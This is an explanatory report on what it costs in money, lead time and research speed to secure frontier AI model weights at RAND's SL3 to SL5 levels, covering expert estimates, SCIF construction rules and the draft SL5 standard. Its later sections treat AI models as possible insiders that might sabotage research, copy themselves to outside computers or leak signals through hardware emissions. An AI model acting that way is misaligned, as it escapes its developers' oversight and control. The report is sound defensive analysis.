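# What it costs to secure frontier AI model weights at the highest levels: money, time and research speed

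## What do the higher security levels require, and what kinds of cost do they bring?

Model weights are the learned numbers that hold a trained AI model's abilities. The weights of a frontier model, meaning one at or near the most capable level of its time, fill terabytes of storage. Many of the companies that train such models (frontier developers) keep the weights on servers they control and sell access to the model over the internet. Ordinary corporate security gives some protection against other people copying the weights. Protecting them from the intelligence services of a major state requires much more, including special buildings, special hardware and rules that change how researchers work. Few figures for the cost of that protection have been published, and most of them rest on expert judgment.

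A thief who copies the weights gets the result of the training without paying for it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organization RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A developer that runs its own model can refuse dangerous requests and ban abusive users, but a thief escapes these controls and can remove the refusals. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos calls the safeguards on models with public weights "effectively meaningless", and the same is true of safeguards on stolen weights. The developer also cannot take a stolen copy back. RAND counted one case,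 arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

### Five attackers, five levels

RAND based its security levels on the attackers they are meant to stop. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracked passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. The experts judged how feasible each method would be for five classes of attacker, the "operational capacities" OC1 to OC5. Each security level, SL1 to SL5, is the protection a system needs against the class with the same number. A safeguard is first required at the lowest level where the attacker has a real chance of carrying out the attack it is meant to stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report on protecting research ideas, reprints the definitions,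 which are summarized below.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | People and time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person with limited professional skill, several days | Up to $1,000 | No tools or access in place |
| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack tools, no access |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; or an insider with fewer resources and real access |
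| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state cyber organizations | 100 people skilled in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations, one year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, the means to intercept communications |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

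The attacker's budget rises a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5, and the claim of protection is less certain at SL5 than at SL4. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most standard state operations, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority ones. Stopping most operations may not be enough, because a developer that interests a leading state may have to withstand several attempts. RAND estimates that such a state can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. The budgets also understate the resources behind each operation, since a state develops tools once and reuses them.

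### What changes between SL3 and SL5

RAND's benchmark for each level lists the measures its experts thought a system would need at a minimum. The benchmarks for SL1 and SL2 consist of good commercial practices such as multifactor authentication, prompt software updates, encrypted storage and outside security reviews. From SL2 upward, the weights stay on servers and off laptops. The SL2 threat model excludes insiders, though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

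SL3 adds protection against insiders. The developer must keep the weights in centrally managed storage on dedicated machines and reduce the number of people with access. Those who still have access work through a narrow software interface that makes copying difficult, and sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. The developer must also run an insider-threat program, hire elite outside teams to attack its systems, and meet NIST SP 800-171, a federal standard for protecting sensitive unclassified information. Finally, it must maintain two independent layers of security, so an attacker who breaks through one still faces the other.

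At SL4 the developer no longer relies on software and general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. One example is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the weight storage. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the limit is 1 megabyte per second, copying them out would take at least 23 days, which gives the people monitoring the system time to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought this measure extremely useful and nearly free of side effects, while others thought it ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use.

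Another SL4 measure is confidential computing, in which hardware keeps data encrypted and isolated from the host machine while the chips process it. The experts widely agreed on its value, but in mid-2024 RAND considered it not yet ready for production. SL4 also calls for occasional integrity tests of employees, vetting of investors, and compliance with FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest baseline for cloud services that handle unclassified data. The number of independent layers rises to four because state attackers may hold many "zero-days", flaws unknown to the software's maker.

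SL5 adds isolation. Except for the copies that serve customers, the weights sit on a network with no connection to the outside world, and nobody may go near them unsupervised. RAND's benchmark calls for eight independent layers of security and protection equal to that of Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information, the US category for its most closely held intelligence. It also severely limits suppliers. For example, software and hardware should come only from the developer itself or an extremely reliable source. Security takes priority over keeping the system running, so engineers may not plug an outside device into the isolated network even to diagnose a critical failure. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve this level.

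The most detailed attempt to turn SL5 into specifications comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that draws on security staff from frontier developers, government specialists and data center operators. Its preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), describes an air-gapped network (one with no connection to any external network) that can span several sites. The most isolated parts of the network are "weight enclaves", where systems work directly with the protected weights. Each enclave stays within one physical facility and runs only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed. Researchers cannot write and run code interactively in the enclaves, so experiments that do not need direct access to the weights take place in the wider network, under looser rules.

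Experts disagree sharply about how much of this a developer needs. RAND's interviewees largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but on SL4 and SL5 their opinions ranged from thinking that the SL3 benchmark would stop every attacker to thinking that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The measures that would most harm productivity, collaboration and culture were the most controversial. Any cost estimate for SL4 or SL5 therefore applies to one particular list of measures, and a different panel of experts might have drawn up a shorter or longer list.

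*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, gives the newest available estimate, calling frontier developers' security "broadly equivalent" to SL3. It credits Anthropic with one SL4 measure, a strict list of the programs that may run, and with part of another, limits on outgoing data, which the company applies in the network but not yet in hardware. The commentary gives no source for the overall grade, and some of the incidents it describes suggest that the grade may be generous. In April 2026 an unauthorized group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access that the company had given to a contractor. Using a model does not amount to copying its weights, but SL3 should already cover weak points among contractors. In May 2025, Lisa Thiergart informally estimated in the talk *Security* that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. If both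 estimates are right, the typical developer has moved up about one level in a year, though neither estimate rests on a published audit.

### Money, time and productivity

Moving up from SL3 takes money and time, and it reduces a developer's productivity. The money goes to buildings, hardware, guards, security engineers and testing, with some spent once and some every year. Each protection has its own lead time, the wait between deciding to have it and the day it works. Once in place, the controls reduce productivity through slower experiments, narrower access and longer outages.

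Lost productivity is the hardest cost to estimate. RAND wrote that SL4 requires significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience and efficiency than the levels below it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found a similar pattern for protecting research ideas, with noticeable constraints at level 3 and a likely reshaping of the whole organization at levels 4 and 5. They expect weights to be easier to protect. A developer can restrict access to a set of files, but ideas travel in conversations, documents and people's heads, so protecting them restricts far more of people's daily work.

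Combining the money, time and research speed given up for security into one dollar total would be misleading. Unlike bills, waiting times mostly cannot be added together, because a developer can wait for several things at once. A loss of productivity continues for as long as the controls stay on. If they cut the speed of research by a tenth, each year's work would take a little over 13 months. A dollar figure for the salaries and computer time lost would also leave out the ground that competitors gain in the meantime.

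Developers can sometimes spend money to limit the harm that security does to research. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should be authorized to access the weights, and some wanted to cut the number to the low tens. Such a cut would hurt research a good deal if everyone else lost the ability to work with the model. It would hurt less if the developer first paid for well-designed interfaces that let researchers run experiments without being able to copy anything. Spending more can also shorten the time needed to put some security measures in place, but this seems not to be true of some of the most important ones.

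### Why the slowest item sets the date

Suppose a developer needs three things before it can operate at a higher level, and starts on all of them the same day. (The durations are invented.) Recruiting and training a larger security team takes 12 months. Building a secure facility and getting it approved takes 30. Getting a new security feature into a future generation of AI chips takes 36. The developer reaches the level when the last task is done, at month 36:

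time to reach the level = max(12, 30, 36) = 36 months

Now suppose the developer doubles the budget. Higher salaries and more recruiters bring the team together in 6 months instead of 12, but we assume that money can't speed up construction and approval (30 months) or the chip maker's design cycle (36 months). The project therefore still takes max(6, 30, 36) = 36 months, and the security team is ready long before the building is. If the developer had kept the original budget and approached the chip maker a year before starting the other two tasks, the chips would have been ready at month 24 and the project would have finished at month 30. The twelve-month head start would have saved only six months because the building would have become the slowest task.

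Project planners call the longest chain of dependent tasks the critical path. In a real program, these chains include several tasks. For example, an inspector cannot approve a building until it is built, and staff cannot move protected work into it until it is approved. Spending more money finishes the program sooner only if it shortens a task on the critical path.

RAND generally recommends that developers get one level working well before they invest in the next. For developers that need to climb several levels within a few years, it recommends starting the slow measures from the higher levels while they work on the lower ones. In a paper on research ideas, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list physical infrastructure, personnel security programs and supply chain verification as the items to plan early. Thiergart and colleagues go further in the draft SL5 standard, limiting its first version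 to requirements with long lead times. These include facility construction, hardware procurement and building organizational capability, which they say developers cannot retrofit at short notice.

The Task Force calls its goal optionality, meaning that a developer has the long-lead parts ready and can switch on a security level quickly if needed. It wants developers to have this option for SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to activate the level within six months of choosing to, though the six months is a target rather than a measured time. The developer pays for buildings and hardware early, so that the lead times have passed before the danger is pressing, but most of the productivity loss begins only on activation. If the developer never needs to activate the level, it avoids that loss and has paid for the construction as insurance.

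## How many years and how much money do published estimates give?

The SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029 is one of the few published figures for how long it would take to reach the top security level, and published estimates of the price are even rarer. Jeffrey Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, gave both a number of years and a share of a company's budget. Ladish directs Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the misuse of AI, and worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022. Sella Nevo (2025), who had earlier led RAND's work on securing weights, proposed a national program lasting two to three years in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* and gave a rough dollar figure for its largest item. The Task Force has stated its goals in Thiergart's 2025 talk, in the draft standard, and in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a web page from the Institute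 for Security and Technology, the non-profit that houses the group.

| Who and when | Starting point | Target | Years | Money | Basis and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladish, February 2024 | Most AI companies between SL2 and SL3 | SL5 | Up to five for some of the research, a figure he attributed to RAND | About a third of an AI company's total budget | Personal guess in a talk |
| RAND, 2024 | Technology of mid-2024 | SL5 | "Years" for some measures, no total | No figure | Interviews with 32 experts; would probably need help from national security agencies |
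| Thiergart, May 2025 | Most frontier developers finishing SL2 | The option of SL5 | Three at most, with the main work in one to two | No figure | Informal judgment; needs industry and government to work together |
| Nevo, 2025 | No facility or plan that could defend frontier systems against top state attackers | The option of SL5, later full-scale SL5 facilities | Two to three for the program | "Tens of billions" for the facilities | Policy proposal; the government leads and pays |
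| Institute for Security and Technology, undated | Practice below SL5 | The ability to switch SL5 on | "Coming years", then three to six months | No figure | Mission statement |
| Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026 | Practice below SL5 | The ability to switch SL5 on | By 2028 or 2029, then six months | No figure | Goal of the Task Force, which had run workshops for nine months |

These entries measure different things. Some are goals and others are guesses, and none is the sum of estimates for individual tasks.

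### The five years, and RAND's verdict

The longest figure is also the hardest to trace. Ladish told his audience that RAND's work suggested it might take as long as five years to do some of the research and development behind SL5. He spoke a few months before RAND published its full report, relying on a ten-page interim version from 2023 and conversations with the authors. The chapters of the full report don't include the number, only a remark that some SL5 measures "may require years to implement", so Ladish's account is the only source for it. He added that he wasn't well enough informed to judge the figure, and he invited people to prove it wrong. The figure also covers only research, so a developer would need more time to build, install and test the results.

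In 2024, RAND thought that nobody could reach SL5 because off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Developers would first have to create several of the measures on RAND's SL5 list. RAND left out anything that would need novel research or whose feasibility was unknown, so its verdict was about missing products, which engineers could in principle build.

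One of the missing products is a device that protects a model's weights while customers use the model over the internet. An isolated network works only for models that no outsider uses. RAND recommended modeling the device on hardware security modules, tamper-resistant boxes that use a cryptographic key on request and never release it. The AI version would run the model on request and never release the weights. RAND also thought developers would probably need help from the national security community to put every SL5 measure in place.

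RAND's two-year-old conclusion has held up so far, though mostly according to people close to the original work. Nevo wrote in 2025 that no existing facility or security plan could both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against a top-priority state operation. He thought the United States would still be years away from such a defense even if its security came to depend on one the next day. In March 2026 Thiergart and colleagues found that the AI chips on the market still lacked some of the protections SL5 needs.

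### Deadlines and durations

In context, Thiergart's one to two years is closer to a deadline than an estimate of how long the work would take. She had just told her audience that human-level AI might be less than two years away, and she argued that the infrastructure had to be ready around then. She also thought the industry was "probably about three years late". She left open how quickly the work could be done.

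The same goes for the Task Force's dates. Thiergart and colleagues describe the main user of SL5 as a developer close to fully automating AI research, and they cite OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028. At that point, they argue, a model would be worth more for its research inside the company than for what customers pay to use it, and foreign states would have strong reasons to steal it. The date of 2028 or 2029 follows from that forecast. But the Institute for Security and Technology thinks, according to its page, that without a special effort SL5 will probably arrive after AI systems can automate AI research.

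The target date has also moved. In May 2025 Thiergart wanted the option of SL5 within three years, by May 2028, and preferably sooner. Ten months later the draft standard allowed for 2028 or 2029, which is up to 19 months later. That isn't alarming for a new project, but it suggests that the later date is more realistic. When the draft came out, the group had used ten months of the one to two years in which Thiergart wanted the work done, and it had produced version 0.1 of a list of things to start early.

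A developer with the option to operate at SL5 would still need time to activate it. If activation took six months, a developer that was ready and began at the end of 2028 would reach SL5 in the middle of 2029, and one that began at the end of 2029 would reach it in the middle of 2030. The Institute's page gives a range of three to six months for activation, while the draft standard gives only the six-month figure. Either figure leaves little time for vetting staff. If a developer begins deep background checks only after deciding to activate SL5, the checks may take most of the six months or longer.

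Nevo's two to three years are also an estimate for preparation. He wanted the White House to coordinate a program that would develop the tools for SL5 without requiring anyone to use them at once, and the two to three years begin only when a government starts that program. For hardware research, he set a goal of at least Technology Readiness Level 5 out of 9, which means roughly that engineers have tested a component in realistic conditions. Several steps remain before anyone can rely on it in daily use. Nevo gave no date for finishing the full-scale facilities, which would come after a feasibility study and small pilot sites that could run models but not train them from scratch. His two to three years cover the program, while his tens of billions of dollars cover construction that may run well past it, so the two numbers don't form a single estimate for SL5.

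Several of these estimates give roughly the same date. Five years from Ladish's talk is early 2029, three years from Thiergart's is May 2028, and the Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimates are for different milestones and come from a fairly small circle of experts. Ladish had discussed the subject with Nevo and others on the RAND team, and said those conversations had shaped his thinking. The Task Force took its definition of SL5 from RAND. The draft standard's acknowledgments include at least three people whom RAND also thanked for their advice, the security executives Jason Clinton, Vijay Bolina and Phil Venables.

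### A third of a budget, or tens of billions

Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of the total budget of an AI company, or of a larger company's AI division, but said he had no well-calibrated estimate. If it took exactly a third, a company that spends $10 billion a year on chips, salaries and electricity would need another $5 billion for security, for a total of $15 billion.

However, a fixed share of the budget is an odd way to measure this cost, because some security costs barely change as a company grows. Protected floor space and special features on every chip do cost more for a larger company, but the research needed for a tamper-resistant device costs about the same whether its first user owns ten thousand chips or a million. If a company's budget tripled, Ladish's share would triple its security bill, although much of the work would be the same. His guess therefore best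 fits the kind of company he had in mind in early 2024 and probably overstates the share for a much larger one. He also didn't say how long the spending would last, and a third of the budget for two years of construction is a much smaller burden than a third of the budget forever.

Nevo's "tens of billions" is for full-scale SL5 facilities that the public and private sectors would build together and the government would own. In his essay, he doesn't break down the figure or say how many sites he meant, how large they would be, or whether the sum includes the AI chips. To find the price of security, one would have to subtract the price of the same data center without it, which would already be high.

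Suppose, as an invented example, that a secure data center costs $30 billion. If security adds 20 percent to the cost, an ordinary data center would cost $25 billion and security $5 billion. If security doubles the cost, each would be $15 billion. A developer that plans to build a data center anyway cares mostly about the extra cost of security, which can't be worked out from the total alone.

The two sums also can't be used to check each other, because Ladish's covers all of a company's security spending, including staff, without specifying the company's size, while Nevo's covers construction for a government program. Neither estimate includes lost research time, which may turn out to be a bigger loss than the money.

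Official assessments have been more cautious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, concludes that closing the security gaps at AI companies would take "substantial investments" in hardware, software, staff and facilities, but gives no amount. It adds that a coordinated effort could bring some improvements fairly quickly.

### One name for several projects

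The figures also differ because their authors define SL5 differently. RAND looked only at the theft of model weights. Nevo also wanted to protect AI systems from tampering and sabotage. Thiergart and colleagues add protection for research and software that could help a rival build a similar model, training data that an attacker could poison, and output text that an attacker could use to train a copy. They also treat the AI models themselves as possible insiders that might sabotage research or try to copy themselves to outside computers.

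Each addition has its own cost. Under the draft standard, for instance, which building rules a developer must follow depends on whether it wants to guard only against theft of weights and encryption keys or also against sabotage and theft of research ideas. Two developers could therefore both plan for "SL5" and build quite different facilities.

The additions also introduce problems that can't be solved on a schedule. RAND avoided measures that would need novel research, but the draft standard could not avoid all of them. It requires developers to screen outside data for hidden attacks, such as examples that an attacker has planted to corrupt a model during training. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available defenses don't work against sophisticated attackers and that a full solution needs breakthroughs. In the meantime they ask for a holding area where automated tools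 and human reviewers check the data before it enters the protected network. A developer can budget for the holding area, but nobody can say when the breakthroughs will come, or whether they will. Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether private companies can vet people well enough without government help, and whether any long-distance network link can resist a top state attacker.

Standard-setters were still writing the requirements in the summer of 2026, so contractors couldn't give a firm price for meeting them. In July NIST (2026), the US agency responsible for technical standards, held a two-day workshop on AI data center security. The speakers included a RAND researcher on a new SL3 standard, Thiergart on the SL5 draft, a colleague of hers on adapting the government's rules for secure rooms to AI data centers, and a member of NIST's AI center on a framework for a data center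 security standard. RAND had published its SL3 benchmark two years earlier, but SL3 still needed its own standard.

Developers haven't filled the gap with their own figures, perhaps because they have promised much less than SL5. In 2025, Nevo reviewed their public commitments and found that Google DeepMind planned SL2 security for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. He found that OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures for models that raise the risk of biological or chemical terrorism. By early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers had committed to securing their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, the attackers that SL3 should stop, while others had made no public commitment.

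### Could AI labor shorten the schedule?

All of these timelines assume mostly human labor. By 2028 a developer may have AI systems that do much of an engineer's work, and some SL5 work looks well suited to them. RAND wants SL4 developers to shrink the exposed part of their systems until people can harden and review all of it, often by hand. At SL5 it adds a search for unknown flaws and formal verification, a mathematical proof that a component meets its specification. According to Nevo, the software at a leading AI company can run to billions of lines, far too many for people to check. AI systems have already shown some skill at this. Thiergart pointed out in May 2025 that someone had just used OpenAI's o3 model to find an unknown flaw in the core of Linux.

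Other parts of the work involve waiting for physical processes or for other people. Builders have to put up walls and install shielding. A chip maker has to design, manufacture and test a new product. Investigators have to interview an employee's references. AI systems can draft the plans and read the files, but they can't make concrete set faster or commit a supplier to a new design.

Many tasks contain both kinds of work, so AI labor would shorten them partway. Take an invented example of a new security device. Research takes 12 months, design 6, manufacturing 12, and installation and testing 6, for a total of 36 months. Suppose AI systems triple the speed of research and design. Those two steps then take 4 months and 2 months, and the whole project takes:

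4 + 2 + 12 + 6 = 24 months

That is a large saving, but even if research and design took no time, manufacturing, installation and testing would still take 18 months. If another item, such as a building that takes 30 months to construct, then became the slowest, the program as a whole would save less time than the device.

The model that could speed up the work most also needs the most protection. If a developer waits for a very capable model to help build SL5, the developer has to run that model under weaker security until construction is finished. This favors starting the buildings and chips early and leaving the software work, which can be done late, to AI systems.

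Attackers will have the same tools and may adopt them sooner. Nevo expects attackers to use new AI tools against existing weaknesses quickly, while defenders have to evaluate a tool, get it approved and deploy it across critical systems. If so, AI labor would shorten the time needed to meet a given list of requirements but also add requirements to that list.

Trust is another limit, and here the arithmetic is simple. In an interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo asked listeners to imagine the chief executive of an AI company who is 98 percent sure of each of 50 employees. All 50 can read the weights. If their decisions are independent, the chance that none of them leaks is:

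0.98 × 0.98 × ... (50 times) = 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

So the chance of at least one leak is almost two-thirds, even though the executive trusts each employee a great deal. Nevo doubted that any chief executive had 50 employees who deserved that much trust. To cut the chance of a leak to 10 percent with 50 people, the executive would have to be about 99.8 percent sure of each.

AI labor doesn't make anyone more trustworthy, but it might reduce the number of people who need access. With 10 employees who are each 98 percent reliable, the chance of a leak falls to about 18 percent. But the AI systems that replaced the other employees would need access too. Thiergart said developers should treat capable AI models as a new type of insider threat, and the draft standard does the same. Nobody knows how to put a figure like 98 percent on a model's reliability when a foreign intelligence service may manipulate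 some of its copies.

### Can any amount of money buy SL5?

Experts disagree about whether a developer with enough money and time would get the protection it paid for. Some RAND interviewees considered SL3 sufficient, and if they are right, most spending beyond SL3 is wasted. Others thought nothing could seriously hinder a leading state, which would also make that spending useless.

RAND's other results weigh somewhat against the view that SL3 is enough. Its experts scored how feasible each method of stealing weights would be, and their combined scores put eight methods probably out of reach for amateurs, criminals and insiders but within reach of leading states. The SL3 benchmark was not designed to stop those eight. Some of its measures may block them anyway, and the experts disagreed widely about the more exotic methods. But SL3 is enough only if the experts overrated the eight methods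 or if defenses against weaker attackers also stop stronger ones.

The pessimists can point to a long record of failures. RAND lists successful breaches at US intelligence agencies, the Iranian nuclear program, US nuclear power plants, Google and Microsoft, all of which had invested heavily in security. Ladish gives the example of the F-35 fighter jet, whose intellectual property alone cost the US more than $50 billion. The US had every reason to protect the designs, but Chinese hackers got many of them by breaking into less secure companies that worked on the plane and using that access to reach the others. The example is weak evidence of what well-designed security spending can achieve, because only some of the money went into security. It does show that a strong central defense helps little if attackers can go around it. RAND similarly argues that an AI developer can't make up for a weakness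 in physical security or in its staff by overspending on software security.

Neither camp can settle the matter by looking at results, because no SL5 system exists to test. Attacks by leading states also often go on for years before anyone notices, and many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A developer could spend tens of billions of dollars, see no sign of theft for five years and still not know whether its weights had been stolen.

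A system that met RAND's definition of SL5 could still fail against a persistent state. If it stopped 60 percent of top-priority operations and a state mounted two independent ones, the system would stop both 36 percent of the time.

Two participants in an online debate about AI safety plans discussed a stricter standard. One wanted security with an 80 to 90 percent chance of stopping China from stealing the weights for two years, even if the theft was one of its top three cyber operations that year. He thought SL5 roughly matched this, and that developers would need it by the time AI made AI research ten times faster. The other, who had worked in formal computer security, thought the goal was out of reach. He first took "top three" to mean the priorities of the whole Chinese state, alongside the survival of the government, and ruled out 80 percent protection against that unless the developer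 never created the model. When the first participant explained that he meant cyber operations, the critic accepted that the threat was somewhat smaller, but he still did not think anyone could expect to protect a file for two years while people were using it.

The critic also expected no company to accept complete network isolation or RAND's restrictions on suppliers. A company that did, he argued, would more or less shut itself down and leave the lead to competitors that had not. In his experience, when a security specialist says that a certain level of protection requires a certain measure, the client refuses it, adopts something weaker and calls it equivalent. He thought he could see this beginning in RAND's own benchmark, which asks for a "strict limitation of external connections to the completely isolated network", although a completely isolated network has no external connections.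 He preferred that developers prepare for the aftermath of a theft, but doubted they would do that either, because it would mean admitting that their defenses will probably fail.

His claim about behavior is easier to check than his claim about probability, which may never be clearly tested. If several developers have built isolated networks and are using them for real research by 2029, he was wrong about behavior.

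Even if SL5 works as the first participant hoped, some risk of theft remains. If attackers try equally hard throughout, an 80 percent chance of holding out for two years means a risk of about 11 percent a year, and a 51 percent chance that the weights stay safe for six years. A 90 percent chance of holding out for two years means a risk of about 5 percent a year, and a 73 percent chance over six years. He also expected that attackers might soon put more effort into stealing AI models than into any earlier target, in which case even SL5 would fall short.

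Ladish and Thiergart hold a position between the two extremes. Ladish thinks that advanced states can break into almost any target, but that doing so is expensive enough that they have to choose among targets. Each time they use a secret software flaw, they risk exposing it, and replacing it can cost millions of dollars. Thiergart was sure that defenders could at least make theft much more expensive, even if they start too late to reach SL5 in time. On this view, security spending makes theft less likely and delays it, and is worthwhile even if it falls well short of complete protection.

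The value of delaying a theft depends on what the developer fears. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nevo distinguished two dangers. One is that a rival country will catch up. In that case a stolen model loses some of its value when the next generation appears, although he thought a theft could still save the thief years. The other is that someone will use the model to do something terrible, and newer models elsewhere don't reduce that danger. A model that can assist with a biological weapon can do so for as long as a copy exists, so the developer has to keep it safe indefinitely.

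## What does a secure data center add in cost and building time?

Nobody has built an SL5 data center, so any cost estimate has to start from secure buildings that already exist. The closest equivalent is the Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF), a room or building where US officials and contractors handle the most closely held intelligence. *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), sets the rules for SCIFs. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued it to give all intelligence agencies the same physical security requirements and to let them use each other's SCIFs. Thiergart and colleagues based the building requirements in the draft SL5 standard on a subset of ICD 705.

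### From sponsor to accreditation

Under the US Defense Department's manual, *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023), the accrediting official, the government officer who will later decide whether the facility may open, must first sponsor the project. The command that wants the SCIF must also obtain "concept approval", which certifies that it has a clear operational need that no existing SCIF can meet.

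A site security manager then drafts a construction security plan, a checklist of the building's physical and technical features, and a TEMPEST addendum. TEMPEST is the government's name for the study and control of signals that leak from electronic equipment, which a spy with a good antenna may be able to read from outside. A certified TEMPEST specialist reviews the addendum and recommends countermeasures. On a military base inside the United States, the specialist normally recommends only keeping cables that carry secrets apart from other cables. A site may also need radio shielding if it is off base, is close to a foreign organization, or shares a wall with a non-government tenant. A commercial AI campus is off base, so it would probably be in this more expensive group.

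The accrediting official must approve the construction security plan before anyone awards a building contract. The plan covers the workers, the materials and the handling of the drawings. US companies employing US citizens or permanent residents do the design and general construction, and only US citizens who have passed a trustworthiness check may install the alarms. Even the address of a SCIF is sensitive, and planners may not label one on their drawings. (A gigawatt campus would have trouble with that rule, since the local utility has to know where to bring the power.)

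During construction, the security manager inspects the parts of the structure that the finished walls will cover. The walls must run from the true floor to the underside of the deck above, with sealant along both edges, and the builders must seal every pipe and cable opening on both sides. The manager then sends the whole file to the accrediting official, who decides whether to grant accreditation, the formal approval to operate. Any departure from the standard needs a waiver, even one that exceeds it.

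Official averages for how long all this takes are hard to find. GAO, the congressional audit office, recommended that ODNI make a plan for agencies to report their SCIF inventories on time. After reviewing documents from as late as May 2025, GAO rated the recommendation only partially addressed. Agencies that struggle to report how many SCIFs they have are unlikely to know how long a typical one took.

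The approvals matter because several of them come one after another. Suppose an ordinary building takes 24 months from the first drawing to the day it opens, and that finding a sponsor adds 3 months, approval of the security plan 2, and final inspection and accreditation 3. (These durations are invented.)

24 + 3 + 2 + 3 = 32 months

In this example, the building opens eight months later even though the builders work at their usual speed. In practice, they may also be slower or harder to hire. Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) notes that limits on who may work on a SCIF can reduce the number of available contractors and affect the price.

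### The price of a square foot

The most detailed official breakdown of costs is old. USACE's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012), from the US Army Corps of Engineers, expired in 2014. It was a tool for early budgets, and its proportions are still useful. A planner takes the cost per square foot of an ordinary government office building and multiplies it by a set of factors, once for extra construction and once for "security administration", which includes the people who watch the builders. The worked example is a 7,500 square foot SCIF in the United States, in a low-to-medium threat area, without radio shielding:

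Extra construction: $252.40 × (0.40 for size + 0.30 for soundproofing + 0.10 for labor) = $202

Security administration: $252.40 × (0.30 for size + 0.50 for threat + 0.10 for the no-shielding case) = $227

Security therefore adds $429 per square foot to an office that would otherwise cost $252, and more than half of the addition pays for supervision. If the TEMPEST review requires shielding, the 0.30 in the first line becomes 1.00, the 0.10 in the second becomes 0.20, and the added cost rises to $631 per square foot.

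Two newer trade estimates come from Plante Moran and from *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction*, an article in the business-location magazine Area Development. Neither source explains how it reached its estimate.

| Source | What it covers | Total per square foot |
|---|---|---|
| USACE, 2012 | 7,500 sq ft, no shielding | $681, including the $252 office |
| USACE, 2012, recalculated | Same SCIF with shielding | $883, including the $252 office |
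| Area Development, about 2025 | SCIFs in general | $350 to $1,000 |
| Plante Moran, 2026 | Larger SCIFs | About $500 |
| Plante Moran, 2026 | Smaller or more complex SCIFs | Often more than $1,000 |

Plante Moran's $500 for a large SCIF is lower than the Corps' figure from fourteen years earlier, despite inflation. The trade figures may leave out security administration, which builders don't necessarily bill for. In the Corps' example, construction alone is $454. In both sources, larger SCIFs cost less per square foot. The Corps' size factor for construction falls from 0.60 for a SCIF of under 5,000 square feet to 0.30 for one of 50,000 or more.

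These prices are for office space, so a developer can apply them directly only to its offices, which are a modest part of the bill. If 1,000 researchers each need 150 square feet of secure office at $1,000 per square foot, the offices cost $150 million. A hall full of AI chips is far outside the range of buildings that the rules were written for. DoD warns planners that server rooms can give off five times as much heat per square foot as an office, and tells them to leave space for a cooling unit with a footprint of ten feet by three.

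### What the draft standard asks of an AI site

Everything on the SL5 network, including the screens and keyboards in a remote office, has to be inside a protected area that Thiergart and colleagues call a Red Zone. Its walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier that blocks sound. Windows are forbidden unless a safety code requires them, and then they must be shielded and unable to open. No wireless device, camera or microphone may enter. Every entrance is a vestibule with two interlocking doors, which prevents anyone from following an authorized person in. Guards must reach an alarm within 5 minutes where protected material is in the open, which presumably includes running servers, and within 15 minutes where it is in approved containers.

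The draft's cabling rules are stricter than ordinary SCIF practice. A protected distribution system is a hardened and alarmed conduit around a cable. DoD requires one only when unencrypted secrets leave the secure area, and it advises planners to avoid them because they need so many inspections. Thiergart and colleagues require one whenever traffic from a weight enclave leaves a Red Zone, even if the traffic is encrypted. A campus with enclaves in several buildings would have to regularly inspect a lot of conduit.

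Shielded racks are the most unusual item. Radio shielding around the building stops signals at its outer wall, and the draft adds a second shield around each rack in a weight enclave that processes a protected model. This guards against outside listeners and against the model itself, which might learn to send messages out by varying its hardware's emissions. The required attenuation is 100 decibels, which leaves one ten-billionth of a signal's power, at every frequency from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz.

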